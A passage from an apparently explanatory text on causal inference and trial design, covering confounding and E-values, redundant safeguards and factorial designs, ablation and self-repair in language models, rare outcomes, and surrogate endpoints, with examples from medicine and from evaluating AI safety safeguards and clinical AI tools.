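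The reanalysis also suggested that hormones were less harmful for women who started within ten years of menopause, as many of the nurses had. The women in the trial were mostly older. Hernán and colleagues concluded that this difference and the length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining gap between the two studies. That is plausible, but their confidence intervals are wide. They also knew the trial's result before they began, and choosing the right analysis is much harder when nobody has run a trial.

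### Smoking and lung cancer

By the early 1960s few scientists doubted that smoking caused lung cancer, although no one could have randomly assigned people to smoke for thirty years. Austin Bradford Hill, who had designed the streptomycin trial, did some of the main observational work with the epidemiologist Richard Doll. In 1950 they compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 other male hospital patients. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. They then followed British doctors over several years. Lung cancer killed 0.07 per thousand non-smokers a year and 1.66 per thousand of those who smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day.

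Fisher, by then a consultant to the tobacco industry, objected that a gene might make people want to smoke and also raise their risk of lung cancer. No observational study could rule this out directly, because nobody knew which gene to measure.

The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, answered by asking how strong such a gene would have to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by b and is k times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. It creates the largest misleading risk ratio if every smoker has it, in which case 1/k of non-smokers have it too. Taking the risk without the gene as 1, the risk is b for smokers and 1 + (b − 1)/k for non-smokers, so:

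largest misleading risk ratio = b ÷ (1 + (b − 1)/k) = bk ÷ (b + k − 1)

This is always smaller than both b and k. So for a gene to explain why smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, it must be more than nine times as common among smokers and also multiply the risk by more than nine. Nobody had found such a gene. A gene also couldn't easily explain why lung cancer had become so much more common within a few decades, or why people who gave up smoking had a lower risk than those who continued.

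VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this reasoning into a single number, the *E-value*. It assumes that the confounder is equally strong in both respects, so b and k both equal E. Solving E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR, where RR is the observed risk ratio, gives:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

E is about 17.5 for a risk ratio of 9 but only about 1.9 for a risk ratio of 1.3, and many ordinary confounders are that strong. If the risk ratio is below 1, an analyst divides 1 by it before calculating E.

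An E-value has to be judged against the confounders likely to be present. In the raw records from the monitoring example, monitored sessions had 5.3 times the incident rate of unmonitored ones, which gives an E-value of about 10. That would be reassuring in most of medicine, but here high-risk sessions were 26 times as common among monitored sessions as among unmonitored ones, and they had incidents 25 times as often as low-risk sessions. Confounding that strong is easily enough to produce the whole difference.

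The E-value also applies only to confounding. The nurses' risk ratio of 0.56 has an E-value of about 3. An analyst might reasonably have doubted that healthy habits were three times as common among hormone users and also cut the risk of heart disease to a third. But that calculation could not have revealed the problem of when the women had started taking hormones.

### Effects too large to need a trial

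Mill made an exception for remedies such as quinine, which were so effective that no careful comparison was needed. *When Are Randomised Trials Unnecessary?* (Glasziou et al., 2007) proposes a rough threshold for this exception, arguing that confounding alone is very unlikely to produce a rate ratio above about ten. The argument is most convincing when the condition was stable before treatment and the effect follows quickly.

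Suppose a shoulder has been dislocated for six hours and goes back into place within a minute of a doctor manipulating it. If the manipulation did nothing, the shoulder happened to right itself in that minute rather than in any of the previous 360. After a few such patients, coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation. The comparison is between the same patient before and after treatment, so differences between patients don't matter.

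The threshold is much less reliable when the ratio comes from comparing different groups, since even a useless monitoring tool would have exceeded the threshold in the company's records. A large ratio based on few cases is also suspect. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) found that most very large effects came from small trials and shrank when researchers ran more trials.

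### Choosing between them

Four conditions make an experiment worth its cost, and each becomes more important when the others are present:

- *The expected effect is modest.* A safeguard that prevents a fifth of incidents has a risk ratio of 0.8 and an E-value of about 1.8, so a fairly weak confounder could create or hide the whole effect.
- *People decide who gets the intervention by judgement that they don't record.* An analyst can't adjust for a hunch. If a written rule makes the decision instead, the analyst knows what to adjust for, or can compare cases on either side of a threshold.
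- *Other things change at the same time.* A new model, new customers or new permissions can all affect incidents in the month when a safeguard starts.
- *A wrong decision would be costly.* If a safeguard is cheap and easy to remove, a doubtful estimate may be good enough. If thousands of people will rely on it for years, the cost of an experiment is small by comparison.

The most common objection to an experiment is that withholding the intervention would harm the control group. This objection is strong only if there is already good evidence that the intervention works and the harm would be serious. Both are true of a parachute, so the objection is decisive there. When a treatment might not work, raising the objection means assuming the answer that the experiment is supposed to find. Before 2002, for example, a doctor could have argued that hormones protected women's hearts and that giving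 them a placebo was therefore wrong, but the women on the placebo had less heart disease.

An experiment may also be impossible because there are too few cases. If a harm happens once a year across all of a company's sessions, randomly choosing which sessions get an intervention would reveal almost nothing about whether it prevents the harm. Sometimes there is no time for an experiment, as when a company applies every available fix during an attack on its systems. Once the emergency is over, the company could still withdraw the less critical fixes from randomly chosen systems to see which of those fixes matter.

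### Three proposed safeguards

Suppose a company is considering three safeguards for its AI agents.

The first is another model that reviews each action before the agent takes it. The company expects this to prevent about a fifth of incidents. Team leaders would switch it on when a job worried them. The company also plans to release a new agent in the same month. The reviews would slow every session and cost several million dollars a year. All four conditions for an experiment hold, and software can assign sessions at random cheaply. Leaving the reviewer off in some sessions would only continue current practice, so the company should run an experiment before adopting it.

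Another proposal is to remove the agent's permission to delete records from live databases. If the logs show about thirty deletions a week until the change and none afterwards, the company doesn't need a control group to know that the change stopped them, because the effect is immediate and total and the mechanism is known. The effect on the total number of incidents is less certain, because staff might lend the agent their own passwords to get work done. That effect could be modest, and the company might need an experiment to measure it.

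The last case is a filter that blocks requests for help with making biological weapons. If there is good reason to think the filter works, switching it off for half of all users would be indefensible, because one successful attempt could kill many people. Real attempts are also so rare that the experiment would probably not detect any effect. The company has to rely on what it knows about how the filter works and on test requests written by its own testers. It can still run an experiment to measure how the filter affects legitimate users. If two versions both block every clearly dangerous request but treat borderline ones differently, randomly assigning users to them would show how many more biology students the stricter version turns away.

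## Interventions that depend on other causes or duplicate them

An experiment measures what an intervention does alongside whatever other causes are present. If those causes change, the effect of the same intervention can change too. A safeguard that prevents most incidents in an unprotected system may prevent hardly any in a system that already has a good safeguard.

### Causes that work only in combination

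When investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they don't mean that it was necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They don't mean that it was sufficient either, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. The philosopher Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, used this example to define an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols:

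fire = (A and X) or Y

Here A is the short circuit, X is everything else it needs to start a fire, and Y is every other way a fire could start.

Epidemiologists use a similar idea, the *sufficient-component model*. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) draws each complete set of conditions that produces a disease as a pie, with each condition as a slice. Removing any one slice prevents the cases that pie would have produced, so people can prevent a disease without knowing all its causes.

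In this model, the strength of a cause depends on how common the other slices are. Suppose 1,000 houses have a short circuit, and 50 of them have flammable material beside the wiring and no sprinkler. The short circuits cause 50 fires. If 40 of those 50 houses had sprinklers, the same short circuits would cause only ten fires.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people a year, and assume that all the differences are causal:

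| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Among people who smoke and drink, the rate is 12. Without smoking it would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. Without drinking it would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142%.

Both figures are correct. Without smoking or alcohol there would still be one case, so the two together account for 11. Since 9 + 8 = 17, at least six cases must appear in both counts, assuming that neither habit ever prevents cancer. Giving up either habit alone would have prevented these cases.

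The same case of cancer can count towards several causes, so the percentages attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. People sometimes overlook this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work might account for as much as 40% of cancers. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cases. The 40% may well have been too high, but the critics' argument doesn't show that it was.

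### Two safeguards that do the same job

Mackie thought that someone who says a short circuit caused a house fire usually implies that nothing else present would have been enough to start it. If an oil stove had fallen over at the same moment, preventing the short circuit might not have saved the house. Engineers create this kind of duplication on purpose when they give a system two safeguards so that one can catch what the other misses.

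Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 harmful outputs in every 100,000, and a company has two filters, A and B, each of which stops 90% of them. The number that gets through both depends on whether the filters miss the same outputs:

| Filters in use | Misses are independent | Both miss the same outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A only | 100 | 100 |
| B only | 100 | 100 |
| Both | 10 | 100 |

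Suppose filters A and B each block 900 of 1,000 harmful outputs when used alone. If their misses are independent, adding A to an unprotected system prevents 900 harmful outputs, but removing A while B stays in place lets through only 90 more. If both filters miss the same outputs, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets all 1,000 through.

Removing one component of a system to see what changes is called *ablation*. It shows the effect of removing that component while keeping everything else, but it doesn't measure the component's general worth. Suppose a company's filters A and B catch the same harmful outputs. The company could ablate A, put it back, then ablate B, find no effect either time, and scrap both as useless. Harmful outputs would then rise tenfold. If the company had left A off while testing B, it would have seen that B was stopping 900 harmful outputs.

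Filters can miss many of the same outputs even when different teams built them, because some outputs are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmful outputs are easy to recognise and each filter misses 1% of them, while the other 100 are hard and each filter misses 91% of them. Each filter then misses 100 outputs. Even if the filters' misses are independent within each group, about 83 outputs get past both, almost all of them hard. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would predict only 10.

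A backup also helps when another part fails, which an ablation can't show while everything else works. If B breaks down 1% of the time, a filter A that duplicates it exactly still prevents an average of nine harmful outputs per 100,000.

### Factorial designs

To learn how two interventions combine, investigators can randomise each one separately. This 2 × 2 *factorial design* produces four groups: neither intervention, A only, B only, and both. *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?* (White, Szubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which men who had been treated for testicular cancer were assigned to either three or seven follow-up scans and to either MRI or CT, so the same men helped to answer both questions.

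With independent misses, the two filters would give these results per 100,000 outputs:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1,000 | 100 |
| With A | 100 | 10 |
| Effect of A | −900 | −90 |

The *main effect* of A is the average of its two effects. The *interaction* is the difference between them, or a difference of differences:

- main effect = (−900 − 90) ÷ 2 = −495
- interaction = −90 − (−900) = +810

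If both filters miss the same outputs, the effect of A is −900 without the other filter and 0 with it, so the main effect is −450 and the interaction is +900.

The main effect would apply to a system in which B was on half the time, which is probably not what the company plans. White and colleagues make the same point about medicine. If B turns out to work, doctors will give it to everyone, so they will need to know what A adds for patients who already get B. For the filters, the effect of adding A when B is already on is −90.

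As with the monitoring tool in high-risk and low-risk sessions, whether there is an interaction can depend on whether effects are measured as differences or ratios. If the filters' misses are independent, A cuts harmful outputs to a tenth with or without B, so there is no interaction in the ratios. The ratios of cancer rates show no interaction either, since smoking multiplies the rate by four in both drinkers and non-drinkers. If the filters miss the same outputs, however, A cuts harmful outputs to a tenth without B but has no effect when B is in place, which is an interaction on either scale.

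### Why interactions need larger samples

The main effect and the interaction use the same four group averages, and each average contributes random error. The interaction takes one effect of A minus the other. The main effect adds the two and then halves the result, which also halves the error. For N cases split equally between the groups, with standard deviation σ within each:

- standard error of the main effect = 2σ ÷ √N
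- standard error of the interaction = 4σ ÷ √N

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction as precisely as the main effect takes four times as many cases.

Detecting an interaction takes an even larger sample if it is smaller than the main effect. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect, for example an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in another. Detecting it with the same power takes 4 × 2² = 16 times the sample. An experiment with 80% power for the main effect would have only 10% power for this interaction, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction would on average be more than three times too large.

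The factor of 16 depends on that assumption. If an intervention works in one group and not at all in the other, the interaction is twice the main effect and takes the same sample size to detect. This happens when two filters miss the same outputs, so a factorial experiment can detect complete redundancy fairly easily.

Some researchers believe that interactions never need larger samples. Another post, *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020), traces this belief to a university web page, which says that with "effect coding", power is the same for all regression coefficients of the same size. This coding usually records each intervention as −1 or +1, which makes the main effect's coefficient half the main effect but the interaction's coefficient a quarter of the difference of differences. The coefficients are therefore equal only when the interaction is twice as large as the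 main effect.

White and colleagues found that only 206 of 22,403 randomised late-phase trials registered between 2015 and mid-2022 were factorial, and they think more trials should be. They calculated that a factorial trial needs fewer patients than a three-group trial (A, B and control) as long as one treatment reduces the other's effect by no more than 24% to 48%, depending on the circumstances. Filter B reduces the effect of A by at least 90%, so the usual factorial analysis, which compares all the groups with A to all the groups without it, would be a poor choice for the company. The company could still randomise into four groups and compare them one by one.

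That comparison becomes harder as the system gets safer. By the earlier power formula, the company needs roughly 1,000 outputs in each group to detect the effect of A without B, but more than 10,000 with B on, because so few harmful outputs are left. If both safeguards are filters that only inspect finished outputs, the company can measure their overlap directly, with fewer outputs, by running both on the same outputs and recording what each would have blocked. This wouldn't work for a training method, or for any safeguard that changes what an agent does next.

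### Three ways to credit a component

A company may still want one number for each safeguard. It could count what A prevents when added to an unprotected system, or what A prevents when it is the last safeguard added, which is the same as the cost of removing it from the full system. It could also average over every order in which the safeguards might have been added. This average is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. With two safeguards there are two orders:

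credit for A = ½ × (prevented by A alone) + ½ × (extra prevented by A when B is already there)

| Harmful outputs prevented per 100,000 | Misses are independent | Both miss the same outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A, added first | 900 | 900 |
| A, removed from the full system | 90 | 0 |
| A, averaged over both orders | 495 | 450 |
| A and B together | 990 | 900 |

B gets the same credit as A on each measure, but only the averages add up to what the pair prevents. The two filters' credits total 1,800 if each is measured by adding it first, and 180 or zero if each is measured by removing it from the full system.

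The first figure is the right one for deciding whether to install A in a system with no other protection. If the system already has B, the second figure shows whether A is worth its running costs. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a fixed total, such as a bonus or a bill, between the teams responsible. It is a poor guide to deciding what to add or remove, because no such decision would change the number of harmful outputs by 495 or 450.

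The same problem arises with the cancer rates. If people who smoke and drink gave up smoking, nine of the eleven avoidable cases would disappear, but the Shapley value would assign only six to smoking and the other five to alcohol.

A component's Shapley value can also change even if the component stays the same. If the company added a third filter that missed the same outputs as the other two, A's credit would fall from 450 to 300. Calculating the values also takes much more work as safeguards are added, since ten safeguards can be on or off in 1,024 combinations.

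### Backup inside language models

Researchers often ablate parts of a language model to find out what each part does. The model processes text in a series of layers, which contain *attention heads*, components that carry information from one word to another. In a common test, the model has to continue a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used this test on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They measured the margin between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. Earlier research had identified three heads that help to produce the right name and eight that act as backups. Removing the three main heads reduced the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, so a researcher who stopped there might have concluded that these heads hardly mattered.

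But the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held these heads at their original output, so that they could not respond to the removal of the main heads, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also proved that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup from a part that does nothing. They therefore measured how much more each head mattered once the three main heads were removed, which is close to the interaction in a factorial design. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, it ranked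 the known backup higher about 40% of the time, so the backups were responding to the loss of the three main heads in particular.

Researchers had seen such compensation before. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed attention layers from a model with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Later attention layers then contributed more, and other late layers that normally suppress the most likely word suppressed it less. When middle layers were removed, where the effect was strongest, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in models of several families and sizes. It was generally incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

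It is less clear that a backup switches on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating parts are mostly *counterweights*, which were already opposing the removed component and oppose less once it is gone. Mill's reservoir would behave like this if its drain ran more slowly as the water fell. Reducing the stream would then lower the water less than expected, even though no second stream had started.

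To test this, they gradually weakened the signal from the removed component instead of deleting it. A backup should switch on only when the signal is weak enough, whereas a counterweight should respond in proportion to the weakening. In four models judging whether statements were true, they fitted straight lines to the responses at three signal strengths, and the lines predicted the responses at two others fairly well. Of the 81 parts they could test, 52 were counterweights.

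This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those models, though five signal strengths can't rule out a gentle curve. The researchers also selected parts linked to words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Gong and colleagues call their backup heads dormant, but that seems too strong, because these heads contributed 0.57 before anything was removed. Either way, the effect of removing one component understates what that component contributed.

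How much it understates this may depend on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models on the same kind of name test. In each model, they removed enough heads to cut the margin by 0.5 if the rest of the network didn't respond. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up for the whole loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, the margin still fell by 0.38.

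They found a similar pattern when they stored the heads' weights less precisely, as developers do to make models cheaper to run. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, though not steadily. So even if this compression is nearly harmless in a small model, it may do more damage in a larger one.

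## Choosing the outcome when the harm is rare or indirect

The harms that people most want to prevent are often much rarer than the incidents in the monitoring example, and an experiment may have to run for years to record enough of them. The usual alternative is to use an *intermediate outcome*, an easily measured result that replaces the one that matters, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. This can give an answer within weeks, but an intervention may improve the intermediate outcome and leave the final one unchanged, or even make it worse.

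### Counting incidents instead of sessions

Suppose the company cares mainly about its worst incidents, such as the loss of a customer's entire database, which happen in 1 in 100,000 unmonitored sessions. If the monitoring tool halves that rate, the earlier power formula gives:

n = 7.84 × (0.00001 + 0.000005) ÷ 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million sessions in each group

At 100,000 sessions a month, the experiment would take almost eight years. By then the company would probably have replaced both the agent and the tool.

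For rare outcomes the formula has a simpler form. If r is the risk ratio, the number of incidents the experiment needs in the control group is:

incidents needed ≈ 7.84 × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)²

The incident rate no longer appears. To detect a halving, the company needs about 47 incidents in the control group, whether they happen once in 100 sessions or once in 100,000. The rate determines only how many sessions it takes to collect them:

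| Rate without the tool | Sessions per group if the tool prevents 50% | Sessions per group if it prevents 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4,700 | 35,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million | 35 million |

Restricting the experiment to high-risk sessions would therefore not make it any shorter. Even if all of the worst incidents happen in those sessions, the company would need 940,000 high-risk sessions in each group, and it has only 20,000 a month. It would save the cost of monitoring low-risk sessions, but the experiment would still take almost eight years because only about one of the worst incidents happens each month. Ten companies of the same size using the same tool could finish in less than ten months if they pooled their data.

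A long run without any incident is also weak evidence that the tool works. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no incident in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when p is greater than about 3/n. After 100,000 monitored sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, three times the rate without the tool. Even if the tool did nothing, the company would have a 37% chance of seeing no incident.

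### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a *clinical officer*, a health worker with three years of medical training. Its tool AI Consult uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal but can ignore the advice.

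*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda ran the study as a quality improvement project, but it was a randomised experiment because Penda had randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic to get the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which officers had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%).

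OpenAI selected the physicians, paid for the study and employed several of its authors, but this probably had little effect on the ratings because the physicians did not know which officers had the tool. The physicians judged the written record without seeing the patient, which is a more serious problem. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 for the others, and a decision can look better because the officer has written down the reasons for it. Two physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error, which is more likely to hide a real effect than to create a false one.

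The 13% also reflects the combined effect of the software and coaching. From March, Penda coached the officers who had the tool and told them how their responses to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. In the first month, before this coaching and while Penda was still fixing the tool, treatment errors were only 4% less common, a difference that chance could explain.

The Korom figures imply that about 57% of visits without the tool contained a treatment error, compared with 49% of visits with it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days later, 4.3% of those seen without the tool and 3.8% of those seen with it said they were not feeling better. Chance could explain this small difference in patient reports, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Still, most of the errors apparently did not stop patients from feeling better within eight days.

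Patients' reports are not always a better measure. Penda also asked patients whether they had sought care elsewhere, and 7.9% of those who received inappropriate medicines had, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Perhaps some patients were satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted. If so, a tool that prevents needless prescriptions could lead more patients to seek care elsewhere, and would then score worse on this measure.

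### Better notes but no clear change in treatment failure

A later trial used patients' health as the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which officers had the tool.

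The physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds that the notes contained an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (interval 1.25 to 2.34). But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

The main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers and gave an odds ratio of 0.77 (interval 0.55 to 1.08), so an apparent slight disadvantage became an apparent benefit. The groups had very different mixes of clinics, partly because the researchers randomised 103 officers rather than thousands of patients. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the tool group, while another had 24 and 329. If some clinics have higher failure rates than others, such imbalances distort the totals, as in Simpson's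 paradox.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the tool's apparent benefit in 14 of the 16 clinics is less impressive than it sounds.

News accounts of the trial could easily confuse someone who saw more than one. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw rates, 2.2% and 2.0%. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which comes from the adjusted odds ratio.

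### What the trial could have detected

Agweyu and colleagues planned for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Patients who see the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less information than an unrelated one would. To allow for this, the researchers assumed a *design effect* of 1.5, meaning the trial needed 1.5 times as many patients as it would if their outcomes were independent.

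The trial had about 4,650 patients in each group, equivalent to 3,100 independent ones. With a failure rate of 2.0% in the control group, the power formula gives these approximate results:

| True failure rate with the tool | Reduction | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 44% | 80% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 32% |
| 1.75% | 13% | 11% |

The reduction in the bottom row is about the same as the fall in treatment errors in the earlier study. If every failure resulted from a treatment error, and failures fell in proportion to errors, the trial would have had about one chance in nine of detecting the benefit. An 80% chance would have required about 134,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, gave Michigan Public a similar figure, 139,000.

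The true benefit could easily be smaller than 13%. Alastair Denniston pointed out in the University of Birmingham statement that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up on their own, so even much better decisions may hardly change their outcomes.

The control group's event rate was 2.0%, exactly as planned, although Agweyu and colleagues partly blame the imprecise result in their discussion on a lower rate than they had anticipated. The problem was that they planned for too large an effect. Halving treatment failures is a lot to expect from advice that officers can ignore, and officers fully followed it in only about a fifth of a sample of 1,000 visits with red alerts.

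A more serious outcome would have been even harder to study. Only 31 patients died or went to hospital, 17 without the tool and 14 with it. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in these events would have required about 60,000 patients in each group, even without the design effect. Treatment failure is a *composite outcome*, which counts several kinds of event together. It gave the researchers 196 events to analyse, but it counts a return visit for unresolved symptoms as much as a death.

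### "No effect shown" is different from "no effect"

In the AI Consult trial, the best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a useful one is quite possible. The data do not establish the abstract's claim that AI Consult "did not reduce treatment failure within 14 days".

To show that an intervention has no worthwhile effect, researchers must choose the smallest effect that would matter, then collect enough data for the confidence interval to exclude it. For AI Consult, that effect could be very small. The language model cost about four cents per patient, so preventing just one failure per 1,000 patients would cost about $40 in model fees per failure prevented. Staff time and setup would add to this, but many health systems might still consider it good value. The trial was far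 too small to rule out such a benefit.

The abstract also calls the tool safe. For death or hospitalisation, the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with the tool nearly doubling the odds. But the paper's discussion warns against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. Because a small trial can miss a real difference, it tends to make a treatment look useless when the outcome is a benefit and safe when the outcome is a harm.

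### An outcome that few people reached

The same difficulty affects research on whether AI systems could help people do dangerous things. In the eight-week study *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main outcome was whether participants completed a core sequence of three laboratory tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used the models.

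Four of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people in the language-model group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to succeed without the models and 40.4% with them, in which case about 75 people in each group would have given 90% power. But the tasks were much harder than the experts and pilot tests had suggested. At the success rate observed without the models, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate would have required about 320 people in each group. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need larger pilots.

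The researchers also tracked how far people got, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. The estimated probability that the models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. A pooled analysis of all the tasks suggested that people would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with the models, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

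This is some evidence of a modest benefit. But the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and getting further is only an intermediate outcome. The language-model group was behind at only one step, where the outcome was final completion of a task.

The abstract's conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures" is too strong for the main outcome, because the interval includes a more than twofold increase. The results of 5.2% and 6.6% therefore shouldn't reassure anyone worried about misuse, though the trial doesn't prove that the models are dangerous either.

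### Heart drugs that improved the wrong thing

Relying on an intermediate outcome instead of waiting for more data on the final one can be disastrous. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these heartbeats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they did.

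*Preliminary report* (1989) describes how researchers first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine on 2,309 patients with extra heartbeats. They then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra heartbeats a drug had suppressed, so everyone in the comparison had already done well on the intermediate outcome.

Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (interval 1.6 to 4.5), and there was about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, called the results especially surprising because the patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an arrhythmia.

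The trial continued with moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers changed the entry rules to find patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped that trial early too, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

Doctors could hardly have discovered the harm by watching their own patients, because some would have died anyway and the drugs improved the heart trace. Tracking other intermediate outcomes might not have revealed it either, because non-fatal problems such as fainting and heart failure were about as common with encainide or flecainide as with placebo.

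### When an intermediate outcome can stand in for the final one

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid intermediate outcome, which medical researchers usually call a *surrogate endpoint*. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for assessing surrogates, explains, a test for an effect on the intermediate outcome must also be a valid test for an effect on the final one. This leads to three main requirements:

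- The intermediate outcome predicts the final outcome.
- It captures the intervention's whole effect on the final outcome. Among cases with the same intermediate outcome, those with and without the intervention must have the same risk of the final outcome.
- If the intervention changes the intermediate outcome, it also changes the average final outcome.

Doctors trusted extra heartbeats because they met the first requirement, but prediction is not enough. Extra heartbeats may partly be a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would not repair the damage. The drugs must also have affected survival in some other way, because suppressing a harmless sign would not have killed anyone.

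The monitoring example shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose 1 in 1,000 sessions has a near miss, such as an attempt to delete the wrong file, and 1% of near misses turn into one of the worst incidents. The company could detect a halving of near misses with about 47,000 sessions in each group, which it has in a month. But three tools could all halve near misses and have very different effects on serious incidents:

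| Per million sessions | Near misses | Share that become serious | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Tool prevents half of near misses of every kind | 500 | 1% | 5 |
| Tool prevents only near misses that were never dangerous | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Tool prevents half, but staff become less careful | 500 | 3% | 15 |

Only the tool that prevents half of near misses of every kind meets the second requirement. The company could not tell from near-miss counts which of the three tools it had. To find out, it would need to observe enough serious incidents, which is what it was trying to avoid.

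*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* says his criteria are important in concept but of limited use in practice. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about finding good surrogates.

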